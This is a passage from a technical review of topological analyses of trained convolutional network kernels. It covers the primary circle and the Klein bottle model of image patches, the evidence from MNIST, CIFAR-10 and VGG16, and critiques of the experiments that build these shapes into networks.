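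Each secondary circle crosses the primary circle twice, at a pair of opposite edges. The two secondary circles do not cross each other, because a pattern that varied only horizontally and only vertically would be flat. The four crossing points cut the primary circle into four arcs and each secondary circle into two, for eight arcs. In a connected graph, the number of independent loops is the number of arcs minus the number of crossing points plus one, so $\beta_1=8-4+1=5$.

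Kernels along a secondary circle keep the same orientation while their pattern changes from edge to line. A long bar in a barcode is therefore not evidence of rotational symmetry until someone has looked at the kernels on the loop.

### The Klein bottle

The secondary circles use only two orientations. If lines and edges of every orientation were common, the circles would extend to a whole surface. Love, Filippenko and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Deep Learning*, who build networks from this surface, describe it with two angles. For a point $(x,y)$ in a square patch that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions,

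$$F(\theta_1,\theta_2)(x,y)=\sin\theta_2\,u+\cos\theta_2\,(2u^2-1),\qquad u=x\cos\theta_1+y\sin\theta_1$$

The quantity $u$ measures position along the direction $\theta_1$, and the pattern varies only in that direction. Changing $\theta_1$ therefore rotates the pattern, while changing $\theta_2$ alters its type:

| $\theta_2$ | Formula | Pattern | Rotation that first restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
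| 90° | $u$ | edge | 360° |
| 0° | $2u^2-1$ | dark line on a bright background | 180° |
| 180° | $1-2u^2$ | bright line on a dark background | 180° |

The row for 90 degrees is the primary circle. On each secondary circle, $\theta_1$ is fixed at 0 or 90 degrees and $\theta_2$ runs through 360 degrees.

Averaging the formula over each of the nine cells and subtracting the mean turns a pattern into a 3×3 kernel. At $\theta_1=0$ and $\theta_2=0$, this gives columns in the ratio 1, −2, 1, the line detector from earlier with its signs reversed. At $\theta_2\approx53^\circ$, the columns are in the ratio −1, −1, 2. This is an edge between the second and third columns, so values of $\theta_2$ between those for a centred edge and a line give off-centre edges, like those on the surface that Lee and colleagues modelled.

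Each pattern has two pairs of angles. Replace $\theta_1$ by $\theta_1+\pi$ and $\theta_2$ by $-\theta_2$. The first change turns $u$ into $-u$, and the second turns $\sin\theta_2$ into $-\sin\theta_2$ but leaves $\cos\theta_2$ alone:

$$F(\theta_1+\pi,-\theta_2)=(-\sin\theta_2)(-u)+\cos\theta_2\,\big(2(-u)^2-1\big)=F(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

In words, rotating an edge by a half turn has the same effect as exchanging its dark and bright sides.

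Every pattern therefore appears if $\theta_1$ runs from 0 to 180 degrees and $\theta_2$ makes a full circuit. These values form a rectangle. Its top and bottom sides contain the same patterns in the same order. Its left and right sides also share their patterns, but in opposite orders. Joining the top to the bottom gives a tube, and joining the ends of the tube with this reversal gives a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side. Without the reversal, the result would be a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

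Rotating or reflecting any pattern on the ideal Klein bottle gives another pattern on it, so the surface satisfies symmetry claim (c) for all angles, not only for quarter turns. But a quarter turn changes every pattern on it, because each one varies in only one direction. Spots and crosses, the symmetric shapes that are so common in depthwise kernels, do not lie on the Klein bottle.

### Telling a Klein bottle from a torus

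Betti numbers depend on the coefficient field, the number system used in the calculation. The simplest choice is $\mathbb F_2$, which contains only 0 and 1, with $1+1=0$. Carlsson's *Topology and Data* uses it for most calculations. But over $\mathbb F_2$ the torus and the Klein bottle have the same Betti numbers.

The rectangle of angles shows why. Call its bottom side $a$ and its left side $b$. On either surface all four corners are the same point, so both sides are closed loops. Walk once around the rectangle, and count a side as negative when the walk follows it backwards:

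$$\text{torus: }a+b-a-b=0\qquad\text{Klein bottle: }a-b-a-b=-2b$$

This sum is the boundary of the surface's only face. For the torus it is zero, so the face closes on itself and encloses a void, and both loops remain. For the Klein bottle it is $-2b$. Over $\mathbb F_2$ the number 2 equals 0, so the result is the same as for the torus. In the field $\mathbb F_3$, which contains 0, 1 and 2 with $1+2=0$, $-2b$ equals $b$. The face then fills in the loop $b$ and no longer encloses a void.

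| Surface | $\beta_0,\beta_1,\beta_2$ over $\mathbb F_2$ | $\beta_0,\beta_1,\beta_2$ over $\mathbb F_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Torus | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Klein bottle | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The barcode that Adams reproduces has two loops and one void over $\mathbb F_2$, which fits a torus as well as a Klein bottle. Repeating the calculation over $\mathbb F_3$ can distinguish the two surfaces. The formula can also distinguish them, provided that the patches lie at the positions it gives.

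The primary circle is the most prominent loop when the densest points are all edges, but it has no bar of its own over $\mathbb F_2$ once the whole Klein bottle is present. The circle divides the surface into two one-sided strips (Möbius bands), one around the dark lines and the other around the bright lines. It is the entire boundary of each strip, so over $\mathbb F_2$ either strip fills it in. The two remaining loops are the half turn of a line and the circuit of $\theta_2$ from edge to line and back.

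### How well the patches fit

Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues had to add patches to their selection to obtain the closed surface. They had kept the densest 10% of about 4 million patches, with k = 100. This selection contained edges and intermediate patterns at all angles, but lacked pure lines that were neither vertical nor horizontal. They chose 30 ideal lines of the missing kind, found the closest real patch to each and added these patches to the cloud. They then computed barcodes for a random sample of 10,000 patches plus the 30, and repeated this with many samples to check that the result was stable.

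The added patches are real and make up less than 0.01% of the selection. But the model determined which ones to add, so the barcode confirms that the surface closes where the model predicts, not that selecting patches by density alone would recover it. The primary circle needed no added patches. *An Analysis on Natural Image Small Patches* later also reported a circle and a Klein bottle in 8×8 and 9×9 patches, so these shapes are not just a product of the coarse 3×3 grid.

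The missing lines show that the patches are not evenly distributed across orientations. Lee and colleagues had already found that edges concentrate at vertical and horizontal orientations, and the secondary circles are aligned with the same two orientations. Rotating the patches by 90 degrees swaps the two secondary circles and so preserves the three-circle shape, but rotating them by 45 degrees does not.

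Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues identify two causes for the concentration of image patches around vertical and horizontal patterns. Vertical and horizontal changes in brightness are more common in natural scenes, and the patches themselves are squares with vertical and horizontal sides. When they rotated the images, the most common edge directions rotated too, so those directions came from the scenes. Lines remained strongly concentrated along the grid's vertical and horizontal directions, which suggests that the shape of the patch was the cause. Trained kernels are also square grids, so if they cluster around vertical and horizontal patterns, the grid could be responsible as well as the training images.

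## What shapes do the kernels of trained networks form, and do they show rotational symmetry?

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained more than a thousand convolutional networks and searched their kernels for the shapes known from image patches. They found the primary circle in most of the layers they examined, though some layers had other shapes as well or instead. Most of their networks were small, with one or two layers of 3×3 kernels followed by a fully connected layer and ten outputs.

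### Digits

The kernels of networks trained on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, form the clearest circle. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained 100 of these networks, each with 64 filters in the first layer and 32 in the second, to a test accuracy of about 99%. Density filtration kept 1,920 of the 6,400 first-layer kernels.

The Mapper graph of these kernels is a ring, and the average kernels around it are edges that rotate steadily from one position to the next. The barcode has one long bar for a loop and one for a connected component. The circle also appeared in networks with a single convolutional layer and in three versions with other layer sizes.

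The second layer gave a much weaker result. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson kept only the densest 10% of its 204,800 kernels and described the circle as very weak. In a companion paper, *Topological Approaches to Deep Learning* (Carlsson and Gabrielsson, 2018), they report that the barcode for this layer did not confirm a loop.

First-layer kernels formed a stronger circle in networks trained on SVHN, a set of house number photographs, than in those trained on MNIST. The longest-lived loop had a lifetime of 1.27 for SVHN and 1.10 for MNIST. A perfect circle would have a lifetime of about 1.7, but the lifetime alone does not show whether a loop falls short because it forms late or because stray kernels fill it in early.

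### Small photographs

The results on CIFAR-10 were more varied. When Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson converted the photographs to greyscale, the first-layer kernels of 100 two-layer networks formed five clusters instead of a circle. The kernels of 48 networks with one convolutional layer also formed five clusters, but different ones, including some around horizontal and vertical lines. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson could not find a significant primary circle in either set.

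In the two-layer networks, the barcode of the second layer shows a loop. A Mapper graph of one network's 2,048 second-layer kernels includes the primary circle and some weaker structures. Carlsson and Gabrielsson also point out a "bullseye" in the second layer, a centre that contrasts with its surroundings. This pattern does not appear in the Klein bottle.

In networks trained on colour images, the first-layer kernels again formed a circle. Sixty networks with three input channels supplied 11,520 kernels, and the densest 14% formed a primary circle whose bar was as long as the one for MNIST. The red, green and blue kernels also formed a circle when each colour was analysed separately. Keeping the densest 35% revealed the three circles known from image patches, a strong primary circle and two weaker secondary ones.

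The most surprising shape came from 82 colour networks without max-pooling, the step that shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each block. Their first-layer kernels formed two circles that cross at two points. The weaker is the primary circle, and the stronger, which Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson had not seen before, passes through lines, edges and other patterns. The two crossing points divide the circles into four arcs, so $\beta_1=4-2+1=3$, which matches the three loops in the barcode. These networks also had only one convolutional layer, fewer filters and less training than the 60 colour networks, so the lack of pooling may not be the only cause.

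### VGG16 and VGG19

VGG16 has enough kernels to be analyzed on its own in every layer except the first, whose 192 kernels were too few for either Mapper or persistent homology to find a significant structure. In layers 2 to 12, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson found that the primary circle was the dominant structure. Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure when they looked at individual VGG kernels, so analyzing the whole set reveals structure that inspection by eye can miss.

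Layer 13 has a different dominant circle, which resembles the unexpected one from the networks without pooling. A similar circle dominates layer 5 of VGG19, a version of the network with more layers, so a layer's position does not determine the shape its kernels form.

Layers in which edges are dominant can also contain other kinds of kernels. Carlsson and Gabrielsson describe only the first two graphs, for layers 2 and 3, as exactly a primary circle. According to *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later article for interpretability researchers, layer 4 adds a horizontal line on a dark background, and layer 5 adds a white bullseye and a crossing of two lines. Patterns from outside the Klein bottle also occur in layers 6, 8, 11, 12 and 13. All this evidence for VGG comes from Mapper graphs, and no barcodes confirm the loops.

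### A circle that forms, breaks and returns

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also followed the CIFAR-10 networks through the first 1,500 to 2,000 training steps. About 400 steps make one pass over the training images.

| Images | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | circle at 400 steps, broken at 500 | circle begins to appear at 2,000 |
| Colour | circle at 300 steps, broken at 500, back at 1,500 with secondary structures inside | circle at 1,000 |

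The exact steps at which the circle appears and disappears are a matter of judgement. For the same greyscale experiment, Carlsson and Gabrielsson see a circle from 200 steps until roughly 900. They explain that most of these graphs are "carpets", filled sheets without a hole, because the kernels are plotted using two lenses. The circle shows only in the colours, as a ring of the nodes that contain the most kernels, which is a weaker finding than a loop in the graph itself.

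Horizontal and vertical edges remained common in the first greyscale layer after the circle broke. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that the layer also acquired a dark bullseye on a lighter background. Four edges and a bullseye would make five groups, matching the number of clusters in the fully trained networks, although no source states that the groups and clusters are the same. The article suggests that the second layer forms its circle to compensate for the loss of the first layer's circle. The timing is consistent with this, but testing it would require preventing the change in the first layer and checking whether the second still forms a circle.

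### How much the settings decide

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson chose the density settings case by case. The table lists the main ones.

| Networks | Layer | Kernels | k | Share kept | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 6,400 | 200 | 30% | primary circle |
| MNIST | 2 | 204,800 | 10 | 10% | very weak circle |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 1 | 6,400 | 200 | 50% | five clusters |
| CIFAR-10, grey | 2 | 204,800 | 15 | 10% | primary circle |
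| CIFAR-10, colour | 1 | 11,520 | 200 | 14% | primary circle |
| CIFAR-10, colour | 1 | 11,520 | 100 | 35% | three circles |
| CIFAR-10, colour, no pooling | 1 | 11,808 | 200 | 32% | two crossing circles |
| VGG16 | 2 | 4,096 | 100 | 40% | primary circle |
| VGG16 | 3–12 | 8,192 to 262,144 | 100 | 30% | primary circle and others |

Some filtering is necessary, because stray kernels can fill in a loop and rescaling magnifies the noise in very faint ones. In *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 1.46 billion 3×3 kernels from 647 trained networks and found that, in an average layer, 12% of the kernels are faint, with all their weights close to zero.

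But the freedom to choose k and p makes the results harder to judge. The two rows for the first colour layer describe the same kernels and are compatible, since a stricter filter can remove the secondary circles and leave the primary one. Still, anyone who tries many settings is more likely to find the shape they expect. Charting the loop's lifetime over a grid of k and p values would show how much each result depends on them.

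Using the same k across VGG16's layers creates a problem that neither paper discusses. A hundred neighbours are 2.4% of the kernels in layer 2 but only 0.04% in the last layers, which have far more kernels. For image patches, using a smaller share revealed finer structure, so the greater variety of patterns in VGG16's later layers may come partly from the choice of k. Repeating the analysis of the last layers with k = 6,400 would match the share used in layer 2.

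Pooling kernels from many networks is another source of doubt because, by the earlier argument from random starting weights, a pool can be symmetric even if none of its networks is. Training on randomly flipped photographs, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, should make the pool symmetric from left to right whatever each network learns. All the barcodes for CIFAR-10 and the MNIST circle come from pools, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson note that they needed more networks to get clear barcodes in the second greyscale layer. The evidence for a circle within one network consists of Mapper graphs.

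A pooled circle could therefore combine networks that each cover only part of it. To check this, one could compute an angle for every edge-like kernel $K$, separately for each network:

$$\theta(K)=\operatorname{atan2}\big(\langle K,E_{90}\rangle,\;\langle K,E_0\rangle\big)$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching cells and adding the products, and atan2 gives the angle of the point with these two coordinates. If the angles from single networks have large gaps and the pooled angles have none, the circle appears only when the networks are pooled.

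### Replications and later work

Zhang's (2024) undergraduate thesis, *Topological Data Analysis and Topological Deep Learning*, repeated parts of the study with mixed results. Zhang trained 100 networks on MNIST and used the same density settings. After five passes over the data, the Mapper graph showed a ring of edges. After 20 passes, the ring was still visible, but irregular kernels had filled the middle, and the persistence diagram, which plots the same information as a barcode, showed no loop. The original networks, trained for about 85 passes, had a clear loop.

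This does not refute the original result, because Zhang calculated persistence on the Mapper graph rather than from the distances between kernels, and the pooling layers were different. But it suggests that even the clearest circle depends on details of the training or the analysis.

For greyscale CIFAR-10, Zhang kept only the densest 2% of the second-layer kernels. These kernels were scattered after five training passes, formed a primary circle with two secondary circles after 50, and lost this structure after 100, when the networks had begun to overfit. This supports the finding of a circle in the second layer, but with a much stricter density cutoff than the original 10%.

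Later papers mostly cite the shapes as established. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) restates the results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and VGG16 and describes them as consistent with those for image patches. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (2022) applies persistent homology and Mapper to activations, so it does not test for the circle in the weights.

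Love and colleagues go further than the original evidence when they write that the trained weights "are exactly the high-density image patches" that cluster around the Klein bottle. The first greyscale layer had no primary circle, and VGG16 has bullseyes and crossings that lie outside the Klein bottle. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson describe the Klein bottle as an idealised extension of the three circles they found. *Reparameterization through Coverings and Topological Weight Priors* (2026) and *From Classical to Topological Neural Networks Under Uncertainty* (2026) also discuss these shapes as a basis for designing kernels.

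### From a loop to rotational symmetry

A loop alone is not enough evidence for claim (c), that a layer contains the rotated copies of its kernels. The tests below and the calculations in the rest of the section are analysis, not published results.

A barcode cannot establish claim (c), even with perfect data. Rotating every kernel in a set by 90 degrees does not change the distances between them, so the original and rotated sets have identical barcodes whether or not they contain the same kernels.

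The case for symmetry thus rests on the patterns printed beside the Mapper graphs. For the primary circle, these are clearly edges in successive orientations. But each picture is an average of nearby kernels, and averaging makes patterns look cleaner. If every kernel in a node were half edge and half random noise, the average of 50 would still look like a nearly perfect edge. The pictures are still needed because a loop alone does not establish rotational symmetry. The unexpected circle and the secondary circles are real loops, but they do not consist of rotated copies of one pattern.

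One can test for rotational symmetry directly, without topology, by rotating each kernel $K$ by 90 degrees and measuring the distance from the rotated kernel $TK$ to the nearest kernel in the layer. If this is usually about equal to the distance from $K$ to its own nearest neighbour, the layer contains the rotated copies. The same test works for the other six transformations in D4.

For the copies to occur equally often, the kernels must also be evenly spread. They do not always seem to be, since the first layer of the greyscale networks favoured horizontal and vertical edges. This need not violate D4 symmetry, because four equally large clusters of edges, a quarter turn apart, can satisfy claim (c). A long-lived loop provides evidence that the orientations in between also occur, which no test restricted to D4 can do.

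A histogram of the angles $\theta(K)$ would show how evenly the kernels cover the circle. It should include all the kernels present before density filtration, because filtering keeps more kernels from crowded orientations and so exaggerates any unevenness.

### Would random smooth kernels give the same circle?

Even a perfect circle of rotated edges may result largely from rescaling the kernels. Dividing each point in a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud centred on zero by its length produces a circle, because the points lie in every direction and the division removes their differences in length. Similarly, if kernels varied only along the two gradients $E_0$ and $E_{90}$, rescaling them would always produce the primary circle.

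The circle would still close, and the barcode would still show a loop, if the two gradients had unequal variances, but the set of kernels would not be symmetric under quarter turns. If one gradient had four times the variance of the other, for example, edges in its direction would be four times as common as edges at right angles to it.

Real kernels have eight free dimensions after centring, not two. To see how strongly the gradients must dominate, suppose that the centred kernels follow a Gaussian distribution with variance $\lambda$ along each gradient and a smaller variance $\varepsilon$ along each of the other six directions. Let $s$ be the share of a kernel's energy that lies in the two gradients. After rescaling, the density of kernels at a given point on the sphere is proportional to

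$$\Big(\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{1-s}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{-4}$$

If $\lambda=3\varepsilon$, the gradients account for half of the total variance. A pure edge ($s=1$) then lies in a region $3^4=81$ times as dense as a pattern without any gradient ($s=0$). The proportion of kernels with a share above $s$ is

$$P(\text{share}>s)=\Big(1+\frac{s}{3(1-s)}\Big)^{-3}$$

This equals 0.3 at $s\approx0.6$, so selecting the densest 30% of kernels would keep roughly those with at least 60% of their energy in the gradients. These kernels surround the primary circle. In a Vietoris–Rips complex, their loop cannot fill in before $r=\sqrt{3\times0.6}\approx1.34$.

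Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson measured the lifetimes for MNIST and SVHN on the densest 10% of kernels. In the Gaussian example, the densest 10% have a share of at least 0.78, and their loop lasts at least until $r=1.53$. If the loop formed by $r=0.4$, its lifetime would be at least 1.1, about the same as the 1.10 measured for MNIST. A lifetime of this size therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything more specific than smooth kernels.

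Trained kernels seem to have some of these properties. Gavrikov and Keuper split their kernels into principal components and found roughly Gaussian distributions in layers without many near-zero or redundant kernels. They also followed a small ResNet during training on CIFAR-10. All components started Gaussian, then the major ones kept their spread while the minor ones shrank. If the two gradients are among the major components, this process alone would gradually turn a random cloud into a circle. The smoothness that Frija-Altarac and Toews measured in VGG16's kernels supports the same conclusion, although part of it comes from the constant grid, which centring removes.

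This evidence does not settle the question. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each kernel by its largest weight but did not subtract the kernel's average. Also, components that each look Gaussian can be related in ways that a joint Gaussian distribution does not allow.

A suitable null model, a set of artificial kernels that shows what to expect without any further structure, would match the covariance of the real ones:

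1. Subtract the average weight from each kernel in a layer, and compute how every pair of weights varies together.
2. Draw the same number of artificial kernels from a Gaussian distribution with this covariance and an average of zero.
3. Rescale and filter them with the same k and p, and compute the barcode.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and compare the lifetime of the real loop with the range of artificial ones.

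If the real lifetime falls within the range, the covariance alone can explain the loop. If it is clearly longer, the real kernels cover the circle more evenly or lie closer to it than a Gaussian cloud would.

In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) already used the second step for another purpose, to set a network's starting weights. They drew new depthwise kernels from Gaussian distributions fitted to trained ones. On CIFAR-10, networks that started with these kernels generally reached higher accuracy than networks with the usual random start, particularly when the kernels were larger than 3×3 and stayed frozen. The covariance therefore captures some of what makes trained kernels useful. They remark that 3×3 kernels have very little of this structure to transfer, so the null model would have to be fitted separately to ordinary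 3×3 layers.

Simpler baselines would not be informative, because almost any collection of smooth kernels would look structured next to them. Untrained kernels vary equally in all eight directions after centring, and so do trained kernels whose weights have been shuffled at random. Both therefore spread over the whole sphere and form no circle.

The more complicated shapes are harder to explain this way. After rescaling, the densest part of a single Gaussian cloud is two opposite clusters, a circle, or a higher-dimensional sphere, depending on how many directions dominate. None of these has more than one independent loop, whereas the three circles in the colour networks have five and the two crossing circles have three. A single Gaussian cloud also doesn't produce five clusters. These shapes are therefore better evidence of structure beyond the covariance than the primary circle is, unless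 they come from pooling networks or channels with different covariances.

The null model does not settle claim (c). If the two gradients vary equally and independently, Gaussian kernels contain edges of all orientations in equal numbers, so the set is close to symmetric under rotation. A network could have this symmetry without any mechanism for copying an edge detector to other angles.

### Why the circle does not explain the symmetric mean kernel

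VGG16 has both a primary circle in most layers and highly symmetric mean kernels, so it is tempting to treat them as one finding. They concern different parts of the weights. With each kernel split as before into a constant offset and a pattern that adds up to zero, $K_i=a_iJ+A_i$, the mean kernel is

$$M=\bar a\,J+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n A_i$$

The topological analysis discards the offset $a_i$ and the length of $A_i$, keeping only $A_i/\lVert A_i\rVert$. If edges of equal length cover the circle evenly, they cancel in the sum, as the four edge detectors did. The mean kernel then contains only the offset $\bar a$ and any other patterns that do not cancel.

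Bullseyes are a good candidate for such patterns because D4 leaves them unchanged. Suppose a late VGG16 layer has 262,144 kernels and no offset, with 1% of the kernels being white bullseyes of length 1 and the rest being edges of length 1 with random orientations. In the mean kernel, the edges almost cancel, leaving a remainder of length about 0.002, while the bullseyes contribute 0.01. The mean kernel would score about 0.87 on the symmetry measure of Alsallakh and colleagues, even though 99% of the kernels are asymmetric.

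Conversely, a circle can look almost perfect in a layer with a very asymmetric mean kernel. Suppose we replace the bullseyes with more edges and add the same faint vertical edge, of length 0.01, to every kernel. This added edge moves each point on the sphere by at most about 0.01, so by the stability theorem the ends of the loop's bar move by at most about 0.02. But the mean kernel now consists mostly of the added edge, and its score drops to around 0.3.

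The two findings also diverge in the last layer of VGG16, where the dominant circle is not the primary one, even though Alsallakh and colleagues report that symmetry scores in VGG networks tend to rise with depth. ResNets would allow the opposite test, because uneven padding makes the mean kernels lopsided in some of their stride-2 layers. If the primary circle appears in those layers too, it does not depend on whatever makes a mean kernel symmetric.

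## Does building the circle or the Klein bottle into a network help?

Finding a circle in trained weights does not show that the network needs it. Several groups have tested this more directly by building the shape into a network and measuring what changes. They mostly froze kernels at chosen points on the primary circle or the Klein bottle.

### Freezing the first layer

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson built three versions of their two-layer digit network that differed only in the first layer. They trained each version on MNIST to about 99% accuracy, then tested it on 26,032 house-number images from SVHN, converted to greyscale and shrunk to MNIST's size.

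| First layer | Accuracy on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Fixed to the primary circle | 28% |
| Fixed to random Gaussian kernels | 12% |
| Trained as usual | 11% |

Each figure is the average of three runs, and the paper doesn't report their spread. Guessing at random would score 10%, but always answering "1" would score 19.6%, because 5,099 of the SVHN test images are labeled 1. The circle helps, but the network still gets nearly three quarters of the images wrong.

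The random-kernel control shows that freezing the first layer is not enough by itself. But the two frozen layers differ in more than their topology. The weights of every circle kernel sum to zero, while those of a random kernel usually do not. On a uniform background of brightness $b$, a kernel whose weights sum to $s$ outputs $bs$. MNIST's backgrounds are black, so every kernel outputs 0 there. House numbers have backgrounds of all shades, so random kernels fill the feature maps with values that the later layers did not receive during training. The circle kernels output 0 on both kinds of background.

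The frozen circle also discards most of each patch. Its kernels are all mixtures of $E_0$ and $E_{90}$, so before the ReLU the channel for angle $\theta$ outputs

$$m\cos(\theta-\varphi)$$

where $m$ is the strength of the brightness gradient and $\varphi$ its direction. All 64 channels together therefore carry only two numbers per pixel, while 64 random kernels preserve all nine pixel values. The result may only show that a digit classifier transfers better if it sees local gradients and nothing else.

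Two further controls, which the paper does not report, would test this. One would subtract the average weight from each random kernel. The other would use mixtures of $E_0$ and $E_{90}$ clustered around a few angles, with gaps between them. If the second control also reached 28%, the closed loop would not explain the improvement.

### Adding circle features to the input

In another experiment, Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson let the network learn its first layer but gave it extra inputs. They applied 64 fixed kernels to each image and appended the 64 results at each pixel to that pixel's value. Kernels from the primary circle helped most, followed by those from the Klein bottle, and both did better than random ones. With the circle features, training was about twice as fast on MNIST and 3.5 times as fast on SVHN. The published curves measure training in steps, and each step takes more computation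 because the first layer has 65 input channels instead of one.

No ReLU separates the fixed kernels from the first trained layer, so the appended channels make some of the information in the pixels more prominent but add none. Under plain gradient descent from random Gaussian weights of the same scale, a network would learn from the channels for 64 evenly spaced angles exactly as it would from two gradient channels (with $E_0$ and $E_{90}$ scaled to length 1), each multiplied by $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$. With Adam, the optimiser that the digit networks used, the equivalence is only approximate because Adam adjusts the step size of each weight separately.

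The ranking of the three sets fits this explanation. The circle kernels span two dimensions, the Klein bottle kernels five and the random kernels nine, so the circle emphasizes the gradients most. Appending just two amplified gradients would show whether the other 62 channels contribute anything.

### Does a longer-lived loop predict better generalisation?

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson suggest that a strong, simple loop is a sign that a network will do well on unseen data. They appeal to Occam's razor, arguing that a network is unlikely to learn a simple structure that fits only its training images.

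Part of their evidence comes from comparing the two digit datasets. Networks trained on SVHN have a longer-lived loop than those trained on MNIST (1.27 against 1.10) and also transfer better. They reach 54% accuracy on MNIST, while networks trained on MNIST reach 11% on SVHN. But this comparison has only two data points. SVHN's digits are also more varied, and some look handwritten, so training on SVHN should prepare a network better for MNIST whatever shape the kernels form.

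The rest of the evidence comes from tracking single training runs. On both datasets, the lifetime and the test accuracy rise during training. This is weak evidence for a link because almost any two quantities that grow over time are strongly correlated. For example, a quantity that grows in proportion to time and one that grows with the square root of time have a correlation of 0.98, even if they are unrelated. The distance of the weights from their starting values would probably correlate with accuracy too.

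Other results count against a general link between the circle and accuracy. In the greyscale CIFAR-10 networks described in the previous section, the first-layer circle broke apart after about 500 steps, but the networks later reached 77% accuracy. A frozen circle of 64 evenly spaced edges has a lifetime of about 1.67 before training begins, when the network can only guess.

A fairer test would be to train many networks for the same number of steps, with different random starts and different amounts of data, and then check whether the lifetime predicts accuracy on new images better than simpler measurements do, such as the training loss.

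### Topological convolutional networks

Love and colleagues developed the idea into a family of layers, which they call topological convolutional layers. A revised account appeared in a journal as *Topological Convolutional Layers for Deep Learning* (Love, Filippenko and colleagues, 2023). There are two kinds of layer for images:

- Feature layers have fixed kernels. They take evenly spaced angles on the circle or the Klein bottle, average the corresponding pattern over each cell of the kernel, and keep these weights frozen throughout training.
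- Pruned layers assign a point on the circle or the Klein bottle to every input and output channel. Channels whose points are further apart than a chosen threshold have no connection. The remaining kernels start at random and train as usual.

On the circle, the distance between two channels is the angle between them. With 16 channels spaced 22.5 degrees apart and a threshold of 45 degrees, each output channel receives input from the five channels within 45 degrees of it. That range is just wide enough for an output channel at 45 degrees to combine edges at 0 and 90 degrees into a corner detector. Combining the two opposite edges of a pen stroke would require a threshold of 90 degrees.

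Pruning does not make a layer equivariant. Whether two channels are connected depends only on the angle between them, so the pattern of connections stays the same if both sets of channels rotate together. But equivariance under quarter turns would also require the kernels on these connections to be rotated copies of one another, and nothing in the pruned layers enforces this.

The image experiments compare networks with two convolutional layers of 64 channels each against a baseline of the same design with ordinary layers. In the best-documented result, a network with fixed Klein bottle kernels followed by a pruned Klein bottle layer scored 30% on SVHN after training on MNIST, while the ordinary network scored 10%. When trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST, the topological network exceeded 60%. The ordinary SVHN networks of Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson reached 54% on MNIST, though with different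 training.

Love and colleagues also tested transfer between two collections of cat and dog photographs. The topological networks again did better, but by a smaller margin. When the networks trained on only 1,000 images, their advantage was larger on SVHN and USPS (a set of low-resolution handwritten digits) than on MNIST.

The training settings may favour the frozen layers. All the networks in a comparison used the same learning rate, either 0.0001 or 0.00001, and trained for one to five passes over the data. An ordinary network has to learn its first layer in that time, while a frozen layer needs no training. Love and colleagues report that their findings were generally consistent across configurations. Tuning the learning rate separately for each network would make the comparison stricter.

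*Topological Convolutional Layers for Deep Learning* also describes the topological networks as easier to interpret, because each first-layer channel shows where an edge or line of a known orientation occurs. The orientations are known because the kernels are chosen by hand. The paper acknowledges that it shows this benefit only visually, and it does so only for the first layer.

### What the noise experiment rewards

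One experiment seems to show that topological layers resist noise. Love and colleagues added random noise to the MNIST training images, varying its average brightness and strength by digit, then tested the networks on clean images. A network could therefore do well in training by recognising the noise instead of the digit. The ordinary network did badly on the clean images, and all the topological networks did much better. Love and colleagues suggest that the fixed kernels smooth the noise away.

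A simpler explanation covers much of the effect. Raising the brightness of a whole image by a constant has no effect on a kernel whose weights add up to zero, except at the image's border. The average brightness of the noise was a clue to the digit, and a frozen circle layer cannot detect it. Klein bottle kernels remove the clue only partly. Integrating the formula for their patterns shows that their weights add up to

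$$-\tfrac43\cos\theta_2$$

which is zero for centred edges but not for lines.

The reported details agree with this explanation. Networks with fixed circle kernels learned slowly at first but were the most resistant to fitting the noise. The advantage of the topological networks also grew as the noise became brighter on average. But zero-sum kernels do not remove differences in noise strength, so smoothing may still contribute. Subtracting each image's average brightness before training the ordinary network would distinguish between the two explanations.

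### The Gabor control

Fixed edge and line detectors were in use long before anyone found a Klein bottle in image patches. The best-known are Gabor filters, which multiply a wave by a bell-shaped window. Love and colleagues show that their kernels are close to a special case. Without the window, and with $u$ again the position along the direction in which the pattern varies, suitable Gabor filters compare with Klein bottle patterns as follows:

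| Pattern | Klein bottle | Gabor filter |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | $u$ | $\sin(\pi u/2)$ |
| Line | $2u^2-1$ | $-\cos(\pi u)$ |

On a 3×3 grid, the two columns of formulas give identical kernels for vertical and horizontal edges and lines, once the kernels are adjusted to have an average weight of zero and the same length. The topological analysis therefore gives a reason to choose this two-parameter family from the five-parameter family of Gabor filters, rather than a new kind of kernel.

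To test that choice, Love and colleagues replaced the fixed Klein bottle kernels with another set of fixed Gabor filters and kept an ordinary second layer. They compared the two on three digit datasets and two sets of cat and dog images, after training on 100 images and after one full pass through the training data. The Klein bottle kernels performed "similarly or better".

The Gabor comparison is the closest the study comes to a matched control, but the set of Gabor filters was poorly chosen. Love and colleagues combined four phases with four orientations, for 16 settings. Rotating a Gabor filter by 180 degrees has the same effect as reversing the sign of its phase, and the chosen values include both versions of every filter, so the 16 settings produce only eight different kernels. All eight vary along a diagonal, so the set has no detector aligned with vertical or horizontal edges, which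 are the most common in photographs.

If such a limited set sometimes performed as well as the Klein bottle kernels, the exact family of kernels cannot matter much in those cases. Where the Klein bottle kernels did better, it could be because they cover a wider range of orientations. A stronger control would use Gabor filters with the same orientations and the same number of distinct kernels.

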